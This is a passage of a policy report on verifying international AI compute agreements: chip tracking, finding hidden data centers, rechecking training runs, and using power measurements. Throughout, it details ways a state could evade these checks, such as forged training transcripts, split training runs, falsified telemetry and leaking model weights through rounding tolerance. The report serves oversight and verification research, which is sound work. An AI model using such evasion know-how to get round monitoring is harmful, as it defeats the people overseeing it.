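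On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the software and would visit customers after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software then covered just over 100,000 chips, or roughly 2% of those Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said what happens to a customer that refuses. None of these examples shows that location checks would hold up against a government trying to extract the keys.

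The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law raises a more serious objection, that a compulsory location function could create weaknesses for attackers to exploit. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the text forbids backdoors. But a ban on deliberate backdoors can't prevent accidental flaws, so the risk depends on how companies build and test the function. Inspections would avoid this risk but cost more.

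Opponents also fear losing customers. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that compulsory tracking would make foreign buyers suspect American control over their hardware. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips had location tracking and a remote shutdown function, according to a statement quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). Nvidia denies building in backdoors. But six companies told Congress that the act would make American chip companies more competitive, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

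The act would improve accounting for exported American chips but would not create a global registry. Chips inside the United States and chips that China makes for itself would need separate arrangements.

### Chips made in China

To account for Ascend chips, verifiers would need access to the factories that make and package them. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that factories capable of producing frontier AI chips are still too large and complex to keep secret. The more immediate risk is that a known factory reports fewer chips than it makes.

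A factory could hide chips by understating its yield, the share of processors that work. Suppose a Chinese foundry makes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 Ascend processors each. It reports a yield of 40%, or 240,000 working processors, but the true yield is 50%, or 300,000. With one processor in each chip, the factory can hide 60,000 chips. At half the speed of an H100, they would equal 30,000 H100s, enough for the example run. Inspectors would therefore need to see the test results, count what leaves the packaging plant, and make sure the factory destroys its rejects.

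Foreign governments can only partly check China's AI chip output by tracking memory. They know roughly how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they allowed China to buy, but many Ascend chips use slower, smuggled or Chinese-made memory. Without access to the factories, they can't estimate Chinese output precisely enough for the balance equation.

Under the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a factory would have to stop production if its country refused to let inspectors track it. That would be an enormous demand to make of China, and no supplier outside China could enforce it quickly.

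### Chips sold before the registry

A registry that begins today would also have to include millions of chips already in use. Owners would declare these chips as the opening stock when the agreement starts. An owner who left out 5,000 chips at that point could still have accounts that balance every year afterward.

Sales records can expose some undeclared chips. Nvidia and the server makers could submit the serial numbers of everything they sold, and the registry could match them against the owners' declarations. Serial numbers that nobody claims would point to lost, scrapped or hidden chips. If two owners claim the same number, one of them may have a dummy.

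Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI's sales-based estimates tie 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to specific companies. Matching serial numbers could produce quite different totals.

Smuggled chips are the hardest to account for, because their owners may have broken American law and declaring the chips would give American investigators evidence. The United States might have to offer an amnesty to get a complete declaration.

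Older chips matter less as the world's stock grows. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the chips that exist when a registry opens would provide only about 15% of the world's computing power two years later. But 29,000 unregistered H100s could still complete the example run in a hundred days. Inspectors could infer from unclaimed serial numbers that such chips might exist, but they would not know where to search for them.

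## Could hidden data centers be found?

Researchers can use commercial satellite images to find most large AI data centers whose owners have not tried to hide them. Smaller sites look like other buildings, and a state that tried could perhaps hide a fairly large one.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden sites. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation falls, because the other two tasks deal with chips the verifier already knows about. But if all new chips go to monitored sites, inspectors need to search for hidden sites only when the agreement starts.

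Some ways of searching for hidden data centers need more help from the suspected state than others, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods on that basis.

| Method | What it picks up | What it needs from the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Cooling equipment, generators, substations, heat | Nothing |
| Aircraft and drones | The same, in finer detail | Permission to fly |
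| Electricity records | A large, steady load | Cooperation from utilities |
| Purchase, permit and ownership records | Equipment orders, construction plans, owners | Nothing for public records, cooperation for private ones |
| Intelligence | Communications, vibrations, informants | Nothing, but the state will try to block it |
| Whistleblowers | What staff and contractors know | Nothing, but the state can punish them |

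### Cooling equipment seen from above

AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends outside the building, as cooling towers or rows of boxes with fans. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists two more features that help distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory: a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with an Amazon data center in Indiana.

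Cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of a site's size. At a Google building in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers, measured their fans and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

This signal fades quickly at smaller sizes, as Koopmanschap and Barten show by comparing data centers with ordinary commercial buildings.

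| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | How much it stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-meter container and has no distinctive feature |

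A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A group of cooling towers beside such a small building is therefore suspicious.

The main test of the 10 MW limit comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed every site below, but there were only four smaller sites, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. A program that finds half of all small sites would still miss all four one time in sixteen. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites Clymer tested, which makes the perfect score on those sites hard to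 interpret. They acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Some large sites are hard to recognize. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

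A data center's cooling reveals its power use, but the computing power per megawatt depends on the chips. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 imply that 10 MW supports nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents. At Horinger, which uses less efficient Ascend chips, 10 MW supports about 4,800. A hidden Chinese cluster using domestic chips would therefore be easier to find than one with the same computing power using smuggled Nvidia chips.

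Infrared images can show whether a site is running. Scher and Thiergart note that a working data center may stay at nearly the same temperature all day, because its chips and cooling run constantly. SatVu, a company that sells thermal images, claims a resolution of 3.5 meters by day and night, according to DataCentreNews UK. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. A suspicious image would give inspectors a reason to ask for a visit, but they would still have to look inside.

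### Electricity records

Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center's load stays almost flat. A utility would notice a constant load of 10 MW but could not tell from the load alone that it came from AI chips. Aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW.

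Ordinary data centers add to the list of candidate sites. In 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated with 70% confidence that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. They thought this estimate was probably too low because it left out many company-run and Chinese sites. They also estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers used more than 0.1 MW.

If one team of inspectors can visit 100 sites a year, visiting 1,325 sites in a year would take 14 teams, and visiting 30,000 would take 300. A hidden AI cluster also might not be on a list of data centers. Millions of American businesses are large enough to draw 0.1 MW, so the records would hardly narrow the search for a cluster of that size.

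Electricity records are more useful for catching a company that is hiding chips from its own government than for catching the government itself, which can withhold or falsify them. They also don't cover sites that generate their own power. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend combining the records with satellite images, since a building that looks ordinary from above may still use an unusual amount of electricity.

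### Purchases, permits and owners

A data center needs transformers, generators and cooling equipment as well as chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest that suppliers' records could expose an undeclared site. They also suggest questioning implausible explanations, such as a large AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion on computing for weather simulations.

Permits help where governments publish them. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally need air-quality permits, which list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Other countries publish less. Even American companies hide their plans for commercial reasons. Meta, for example, used a holding company called Wildcat LLC for a project, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*.

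Public information can be used to identify the owners of AI chips much more often than their locations. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 78% of the world's AI chips to a company, but had found the sites of only 15%. They write "chips" but almost certainly mean H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power, so the percentages are shares of computing power rather than of physical chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses that unit, and Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 1.12 million for China matches Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese holdings in H100-equivalents.

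Epoch AI has since located much more. Its *AI data centers* put the share at 44% in September 2026, across 86 sites, and at 46% by December 3, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Most of these sites are in the United States, and the researchers concentrated on the largest sites. Much of the missing share is probably in data centers that are not hidden but that Epoch AI has not yet cataloged.

Koopmanschap and Barten use the ownership figures to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. They expect that researchers could trace most of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner, leaving around a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very loose, since a million H100-equivalents could carry out 34 of the example runs at once. It also assumes that chips with a known owner are not hidden, but a company or government could own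 chips openly and still keep some at a secret site.

### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Intelligence agencies can search without permission, but the usual technical methods have limits. Most of the data that chips exchange during training stays inside the data center, so intercepting outside communications reveals little. Sensors can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, even underground, but someone has to place them near the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but are little use for searching a whole country. Agencies can combine these methods with informants and satellites, but how well that works is secret, and this is one of the largest uncertainties in any estimate of what a state could hide.

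Whistleblowers can report a site that looks ordinary from outside. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial violations 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export rules. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) recommends extending these rewards to people who report unauthorized training runs. Such a program could start immediately because it does not need new chips.

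Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against companies and other private groups but not against states. An American reward may persuade an engineer in California to come forward, but an engineer at a secret government site abroad faces much greater danger, and it would be hard for the program to reach or protect them. Smaller sites also have fewer employees who could talk.

### How much could a state hide?

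The 10 MW limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state does try, inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Their conclusion is a judgment because no one has tested detection against deliberate concealment at these sizes, and they list the subject among the weaknesses of their analysis. Baker and colleagues also expect inspectors to struggle against well-hidden sites that have strong security.

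The example run's 29,000 H100s fall within this range. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s could finish that run in about a month, but it would need about 290 days for a run ten times as large and nearly eight years for one a hundred times as large. Searches for hidden sites therefore protect much better against enormous runs than against runs of 10^26 FLOP.

Using several methods improves the odds of finding a hidden data center if the methods fail for different reasons. Two independent methods that each find half of all hidden sites would together find three quarters. But a government that can hide a building from satellites can probably also control its electricity records and watch its staff, so the real improvement would be smaller.

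### Smaller requirements and linked sites

Better algorithms will make hidden sites harder to find by reducing the hardware they need. Rahman cites an estimate that the efficiency of training algorithms triples every year. At that pace, the example run, which needs 37 MW of H100s, could be matched in about 14 months by one that trains an equally capable model just as quickly with less than 10 MW. More efficient chips would shorten those 14 months.

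A developer could also split a training run among several sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training across several clusters from training on hardware contributed by volunteers. Ordinary training needs very fast links, but newer methods let each site work longer between updates and compress the updates it sends, so much slower links are enough. Four sites sharing the example run would each draw a little over 9 MW, just below the satellite limit.

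Published training runs over ordinary internet connections are still far smaller than the example run. Ansari cites earlier models of up to 10 billion parameters. The largest run that Rahman found trained Covenant-72B, a model with about 72 billion parameters, and used 4.8 x 10^23 FLOP, about one two-hundredth of the compute in the example run.

Rahman's simulation suggests that a run of 10^26 FLOP would also be possible over slow connections, even if every site were very small. But it would need several billion dollars' worth of hardware, and the model would be only about as good as one from an ordinary run a fifth of the size. The simulation relies on experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters, so its results for much larger runs are uncertain. Large technology companies are still improving these training methods, and Ansari warns that training runs could become much harder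 to detect within a decade.

These experiments are less relevant to states and companies that can build fast connections between their own sites. Rahman cites Sevilla and Troynikov's conclusion that a developer could link 23 large data centers with 4,800 km of fiber for a single training run. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts, and each would be large enough for satellites to find. A few medium-sized hidden sites with fast connections are a more serious problem for a verifier, because they are less visible than huge data centers and avoid most of the inefficiency of slow links.

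Dividing a run among more sites also gives inspectors more chances to find it. If each site has a 10% chance of being found, independently of the others, inspectors have a 34% chance of finding at least one of four sites and an 88% chance of finding at least one of twenty. Evidence from one site may lead them to the rest. Rahman adds that an operation with hundreds of sites needs many more people to buy, install and repair equipment, and any of them could report it. Such an operation also needs more chips in total to make up for lost efficiency, so a chip registry is more likely to expose it.

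## How can a foreign training run be checked without exposing the model?

Inspectors who have counted a data center's chips still don't know what the chips have been computing. Suppose a state declares a cluster of 29,000 H100s and reports that it spent 100 days training one permitted model there. The state, as the prover, has to show that the run happened as described and that it accounts for the work the cluster could have done in that time. The verifier, a foreign government or an international agency, has to confirm both points without learning the model's weights, training data or code.

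A verifier could in principle repeat the entire run and compare the results, but it would need the secret data and code, and repeating every run would take as much computing power as all the developers use combined. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a small part of a run on equipment that doesn't leak secrets.

### Snapshots, samples and transcripts

Much of this research starts from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model from 2022. Shavit's scheme has four steps:

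1. At random moments, the firmware on a chip (its built-in control software) briefly stops the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the prover's storage. It also calculates a hash of this snapshot and saves the hash where the prover can't change it. A hash is a short string that changes completely if even one bit of the data changes, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the data.
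2. Inspectors choose chips at random from a full list of the prover's chips. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
3. For each snapshot, the prover submits a training transcript. This consists of the code and settings, the training data in order of use, and full copies of the weights, called checkpoints, that the prover saved at intervals. At this stage the verifier receives only hashes of these files.
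4. The verifier picks segments of the run, each between two neighboring checkpoints. A cluster that both sides trust repeats the training in those segments and compares the results with the prover's checkpoints and the logged weights.

The scheme relies on a false training history being hard to invent. A run's data and settings almost completely determine the weights on the chip, so a prover who wants to hide the real run has to find another plausible run that produces the same weights. Once the verifier has confirmed the transcript, it can work out how much computing the run took and check what kind of data was used.

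A prover might instead report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to begin with random weights that a published formula generates from a short number, so that the verifier can confirm the starting point.

The number of chips inspectors must examine depends on what share of the prover's chips took part in the run and logged a snapshot during it. If chips log *f* snapshots a day on average, a chip that works for *t* days logs at least one with probability 1 − e^(−*ft*). Shavit assumes each chip logs one snapshot every ten days on average. Snapshots from early in a run prove nothing, because the prover could have stopped there, so suppose only those from the last 50 days of the 100-day run count. By the end, 99.3% of the participating chips would have logged a useful snapshot. If the prover owns 1.1 million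 chips and used 29,000 of them, inspectors who examine 87 random chips have a 90% chance of finding at least one useful snapshot.

Catching smaller runs requires many more inspections. Shavit considers a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Their combined computing power is close to the world's total in mid-2026. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. A prover gains little by using fewer chips for longer, since inspectors then have more chances to find each one.

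The logging is harder to arrange than the sampling. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit knew of no reliable way for firmware to recognize a training run. Until someone finds one, the prover would have to leave some chips out of the system. Many older chips also lack the security features required for logging.

### Proofs of learning and of training data

Shavit took the idea of repeating segments of training from Hengrui Jia and colleagues' *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which is about proving ownership of a model. A company that trained a model has its checkpoints and a record of the data used between them, which someone who stole only the finished weights would lack. To test a claim of ownership, a verifier repeats the training between a few pairs of checkpoints and sees whether each result is close to the later checkpoint. This should take less computation than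 the full training run.

Other researchers soon found ways to forge these records. A treaty verifier also faces a more capable opponent than a judge in an ownership dispute does. A thief wants to spend less than the model cost to train, but a state might spend more to hide a violation. The state also knows the true history of the run.

Shavit therefore sets a stricter standard based on two times. The verifier needs time *J* for its check, and a cheat would need time *F* to construct a substantially false transcript that passes. A good protocol has a small *J* and an *F* so large that cheating is impractical. Shavit leaves finding a protocol with a proven *F* to future research.

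In practice, verifiers would have to rely on tests that catch the known kinds of forgery. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents several. One uses the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just seen. The test measures this memorization by subtracting the model's error on a piece of training data from its average error on similar data held back from training. In an honest transcript, memorization of each segment's data is highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, a pattern that a made-up checkpoint doesn't show.

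Another test stops the prover from choosing data that would steer the model toward weights it already has. The prover must calculate a number from the hashes of all its training data, and this number sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different order, so the prover can't plan the course of training in advance.

Choi and colleagues tried these tests on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters (weights), and on published models with up to a billion. The tests detected records that joined two separate runs, records with artificial checkpoints in between, and cases where a prover had skipped part of the declared data. Checking 1% of the data in every segment takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. For the 10^26 FLOP run, this would take 1,000 H100s about 38 days.

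Undeclared extra data is harder to catch. The memorization test can't detect it, because the verifier doesn't know which data to test. Repeating the right segment of training reveals it. A large addition in a few segments also causes a suspiciously large change in the weights, but a modest one could go unnoticed. Choi and colleagues also warn that a combination of attacks might defeat tests that catch each attack alone.

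The method has a larger gap for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The training data is generated during the run, so the prover can't fix its order beforehand. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily for their leading models, so a verifier would need another method for that part of the training.

### Why honest reruns don't match exactly

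A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it adds the 4s one at a time, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

AI chips add thousands of products at a time and round as they go, so the order of addition slightly changes the result. That order depends on the type of chip, the software, the number of inputs processed together and how the cluster divides the work. Each training step starts from the result of the last one, so these tiny differences grow during the run. Two honest runs with the same data and settings therefore end with slightly different weights.

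The verifier therefore has to accept results that are close enough. Choi and colleagues measure the gap between the repeated and the reported checkpoint relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

**gap between the two results ÷ average distance the weights moved < tolerance**

If the weights moved by 10 units and the two results are 0.1 apart, the error is 1%. The verifier can repeat honest segments several times to learn how much the results normally vary, then set the tolerance slightly above that. If the tolerance is too low, the verifier will accuse honest provers, and if it is too high, a cheat will have room to change the training. Restarting each segment from a reported checkpoint keeps the differences from building up over the whole run.

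Checking a training run is harder when developers use different types of chip. Shavit suggests a separate trusted cluster for each type, so an agreement between the United States and China might need one with Nvidia chips, one with Google's TPUs and one with Huawei's Ascends. Each country would have to let the other help run a cluster of its best chips.

Better software could reduce the tolerance needed when comparing a repeated computation with the original. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that inference on many fast systems already gives bit-for-bit identical results if the hardware, software and number of inputs per batch stay the same. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that does this for a large commercial model, reportedly with little loss of speed. A training run on tens of thousands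 of chips is harder to repeat this precisely, especially on a much smaller trusted cluster that has to divide the work differently.

### Rechecking a declared run

Suppose the prover declares the 10^26 FLOP run and saves a checkpoint every 2.4 hours. The checkpoints divide the run into 1,000 segments of 10^23 FLOP each. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s would take 2.9 days to repeat one segment.

The prover hands over hashes of all the checkpoints and data. The verifier chooses 20 segments at random only after receiving the hashes, so the prover can't prepare those 20 and neglect the rest. Honest reruns differ by about 1%, and the verifier has set the tolerance at 2%. The error is close to 1% in 19 segments but 14% in the other. A faulty chip or a wrong entry in the records could explain the 14% error, so it doesn't prove a violation. But the prover has to account for that segment, and the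 verifier has a reason to rerun the neighboring segments.

The chance of finding a false segment depends on how many there are:

| Share of segments falsified | 20 rechecked | 100 rechecked | 300 rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 65% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| *Time on 1,000 H100s* | *58 days* | *289 days* | *868 days* |

Checking twenty segments is enough to catch a prover who falsified a tenth of the run, but finding a 1% falsification with confidence would take more than two years. A 1% falsification hardly matters if the agreement limits total computing, but it could matter a great deal if the agreement bans certain training data, because a small amount of that data might be enough to teach a model something dangerous.

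Shorter segments would greatly reduce the computation needed for the checks. If the run had 100,000 segments, repeating 300 of them would take under nine days. But saving that many checkpoints would require a lot of storage, since each can fill terabytes. Choi and colleagues suggest that the prover could instead repeat a chosen segment on its own cluster, saving more checkpoints within it. The verifier would then pick a smaller piece, and they would repeat the process until the piece took little computation to check. Records of power use might also help the verifier choose which segments to check.

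The verifier still has to establish that the declared run took up all of the cluster's time. At 40% utilization, the run takes all 100 days. If the same code reaches 50% on the trusted cluster, the run needed only 80 days, and the prover has to explain what the chips did for the other 20. A modest difference would not prove that the chips did other work, because large clusters lose more time to communication than small ones.

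### A data center that both sides trust

The tests need the real weights and data. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier can see both and will keep them secret, but a rival state would not agree to that. Shavit proposes running the tests in a cluster with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The prover loads its files into the cluster, which confirms that they match the earlier hashes, runs the tests and reports only a pass or a fail. The information barrier that physicists designed for inspecting warheads works on the same principle.

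Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a neutral data center that the parties to an agreement would build, maintain and guard together. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, such as that training spread over many small sites works almost as well as training at a single site, and that a treaty would have to cover military and intelligence uses of AI. They conclude that states can't yet verify rules on data center computing, but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

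Each pass-or-fail result reveals at most one bit, so even 1,000 tests could extract only a tiny part of a model that fills terabytes. But a single bit can be valuable if it reveals whether the training data included intercepted messages. The prover would therefore want to read every test before it runs.

Shavit, however, expects verifiers to keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods, so that provers can't design a forgery to pass them. The two sides could compromise by having the prover hand over its hashes first and review the tests afterward, when it can no longer change the transcript. Each secret test would then work only once, because the prover would know about it the next time.

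Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Each side has to trust the building, the software and the chips. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The building is easier to check because, as Baker and colleagues suggest, the cameras and design checks that nuclear inspectors use would also work there.

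A neutral data center can check only what the prover brings to it, so it also needs reliable hashes from the prover's own cluster to keep the prover from bringing in a cleaned-up version of its work. Shavit proposes getting these hashes from firmware, while Harack and colleagues consider getting them from confidential computing or devices on the network.

### Confidential computing

Some leading AI chips can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read. The chip encrypts the data in this area and uses a secret key to sign a statement of which program is running. The prover's cluster could use this feature to produce signed hashes of its data, code and weights during training.

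Harack and colleagues think the feature could quickly cover an important part of the world's AI hardware because it already exists. New verification features would take years to reach enough chips, and would need the cooperation of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei.

The weak point of confidential computing is that the prover has the chip. Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat the protections, though most such attacks leave damage that an inspector could see. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that both sides inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously. They also list resistance to extremely sophisticated attacks among the questions that most need research. Confidential computing may be good enough for a government checking a company, but a government checking a rival state would need other safeguards too.

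### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography offers a way to check a training run without trusting the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover show a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret data behind it. If the statement is false, the prover has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes. In principle, a state could prove that its declared code and data produced a certain model, and the verifier could check the proof on an ordinary computer.

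The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that until recently researchers considered the method impractical for training large neural networks, and that most early work dealt with much simpler models. The proof can hide the data and the weights, but the verifier has to know which training procedure it covers, and companies often treat that procedure as a trade secret.

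*Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes Kaizen, a system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues that proves individual training steps and combines the proofs so that the final one stays short. Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. Even if GPT-2 steps were no harder to prove, proving all 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take more than six months.

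*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by proving only how a finished model scores on a test. The developer first commits to the model by publishing a hash-like code for its weights. The auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the model's score on them. Because the developer has already committed to the weights, it can't adjust the model to suit the test.

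The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters. For inputs of 512 tokens (short pieces of text), producing the proof took 131 seconds and checking it took less than half a second. These times come from benchmarks of the model's main operations, so a complete proof could take longer. The proof applies to a copy of the weights that the developer has rounded to whole numbers, which avoids much of the computation needed to prove ordinary computer arithmetic.

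This could help with an agreement that requires models to pass safety tests. But a test score can't be used to determine how much computing went into the model or what else the cluster did, so it can't be used to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP. Recomputation remains the more practical way to check compliance with such a limit.

### Hashing everything that enters and leaves

A prover gains much less from a secret training run if it can't get the model or its results out of the data center. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable that connects a cluster to the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic and gives the verifier only the hashes. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the prover has to send the original data behind them to a separate facility. That facility repeats the computation and checks that the result has the same hash.

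Earlier proposals generally needed a processor that both sides trusted, but this design lets each side watch the other's. Simple glass splitters divide the light in an optical fiber, so the prover can see exactly what goes to the verifier, and the verifier can see whether the prover has altered it. The device also rewrites the technical labels on each packet of data and evens out the timing, because a prover could hide messages in the labels or the timing. Both sides contribute to the random numbers it uses, so neither can control them.

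Other parts of the check still require trust. Someone has to guard the site and make sure no other cable or radio link leaves it, and the prover has to trust the facility that repeats its computations.

The design is untested as a physical device. A Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips serving users could send out 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) per second, about 8,000 times as much. They point out that commercial equipment already does parts of the job at 100 gigabits per second or more. Even in a deliberately wasteful case, a year's records would fit on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center.

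Rounding creates the largest leak. Because the facility has to tolerate small differences when it repeats a computation, a prover could hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token that a model sends to users. In the worst case, where the prover controls every output, a cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact repetition is valuable because it removes the need for this tolerance. Faked hardware failures could also carry information, but only about a thousand bits a day.

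The proposal covers the traffic of models that serve users. It doesn't directly verify a training run or stop secret work inside the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues are developing similar devices for the links between chips, and these could record parts of the computation.

### From GPT-2 to 10^26 FLOP

Nobody knows how well the test would work on a frontier model, because the experiments so far have been tiny by comparison. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run used about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, and the example run is 15 million times as large. Choi and colleagues found that the memorization effect is stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but that it seems to weaken near the end of training, when the weights change less.

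The cost of trusted hardware is equally uncertain. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can recheck part of a 10^26 FLOP run, but an agreement might cover dozens of runs, many of them much larger, across several types of chip. Harack and colleagues say a realistic plan for a neutral data center still has to be developed. Their five-year estimate therefore depends on states building and defending a system whose parts exist but have not been combined.

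Companies could start testing those parts without a treaty. Shavit suggests that they publish hashes of their training transcripts and help one another check them. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, using one server to represent the data center and another to represent the verification facility. Such a trial could measure rounding differences and costs, but experts would have to try hard to break the system to show whether it could withstand an attack by a state.

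## What do power and other outside measurements reveal?

A power meter on a data center's supply cable can give a foreign verifier evidence of what the chips inside are doing, even if the verifier trusts neither the chips nor their software. Recomputation checks the work a prover declares, but the prover could run something else on the same cluster. That hidden work also uses electricity, so it changes the current the cluster draws.

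Chips also report their own power use, temperature and memory traffic. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish AI training from other work using nine such readings, taken once a second from nine models of Nvidia chip. It was 98.2% accurate and mistook other work for training 3% of the time. On the hardest disguised workloads, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87%.

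These results assume that the prover can't falsify the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that a prover who controls the software could replay readings from permitted work while running something else, and that no improvement to the classifier would help. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores timing measurements for cases where the verifier trusts neither the chip nor its host computer, but these tests still run on the prover's hardware.

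A sensor that the verifier owns and seals avoids this problem, although someone has to install and guard it at the prover's site. It records only current, not weights, code or training data. Some information can still leak. Researchers have recovered the structure of neural networks, and even their weights, from chips' electromagnetic signals. A prover could therefore insist on a sensor that takes fewer readings per second, which should reveal less. Gargiulo and Kulp's accuracy fell by only about two percentage points when they cut that rate by a factor of 256.

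### Why training has a rhythm

A chip draws more power when more of its transistors are switching, so its current rises and falls with the arithmetic it does. Training repeats three phases thousands of times: a forward pass through the network, a backward pass that calculates the changes to the weights, and an update that applies them. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. During the update, the chip spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, so the current dips.

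A large cluster's power draw has a second, bigger dip. Its chips have to exchange results before any of them can start the next step, so they all do less arithmetic at the same moment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a published model in which this exchange happens about once a second and power drops by around 30% each time.

Inference is less regular. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) reports that reading a user's prompt takes intense arithmetic and draws more power than generating the answer, and that chips sit idle between requests. Because requests arrive at different times, the peaks on different chips partly cancel out. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier finding that cloud operators could safely promise about 21% more power than they had when their servers were doing inference, but only about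 3% more when the servers were training, because the training peaks coincided.

### Classifying work on one chip

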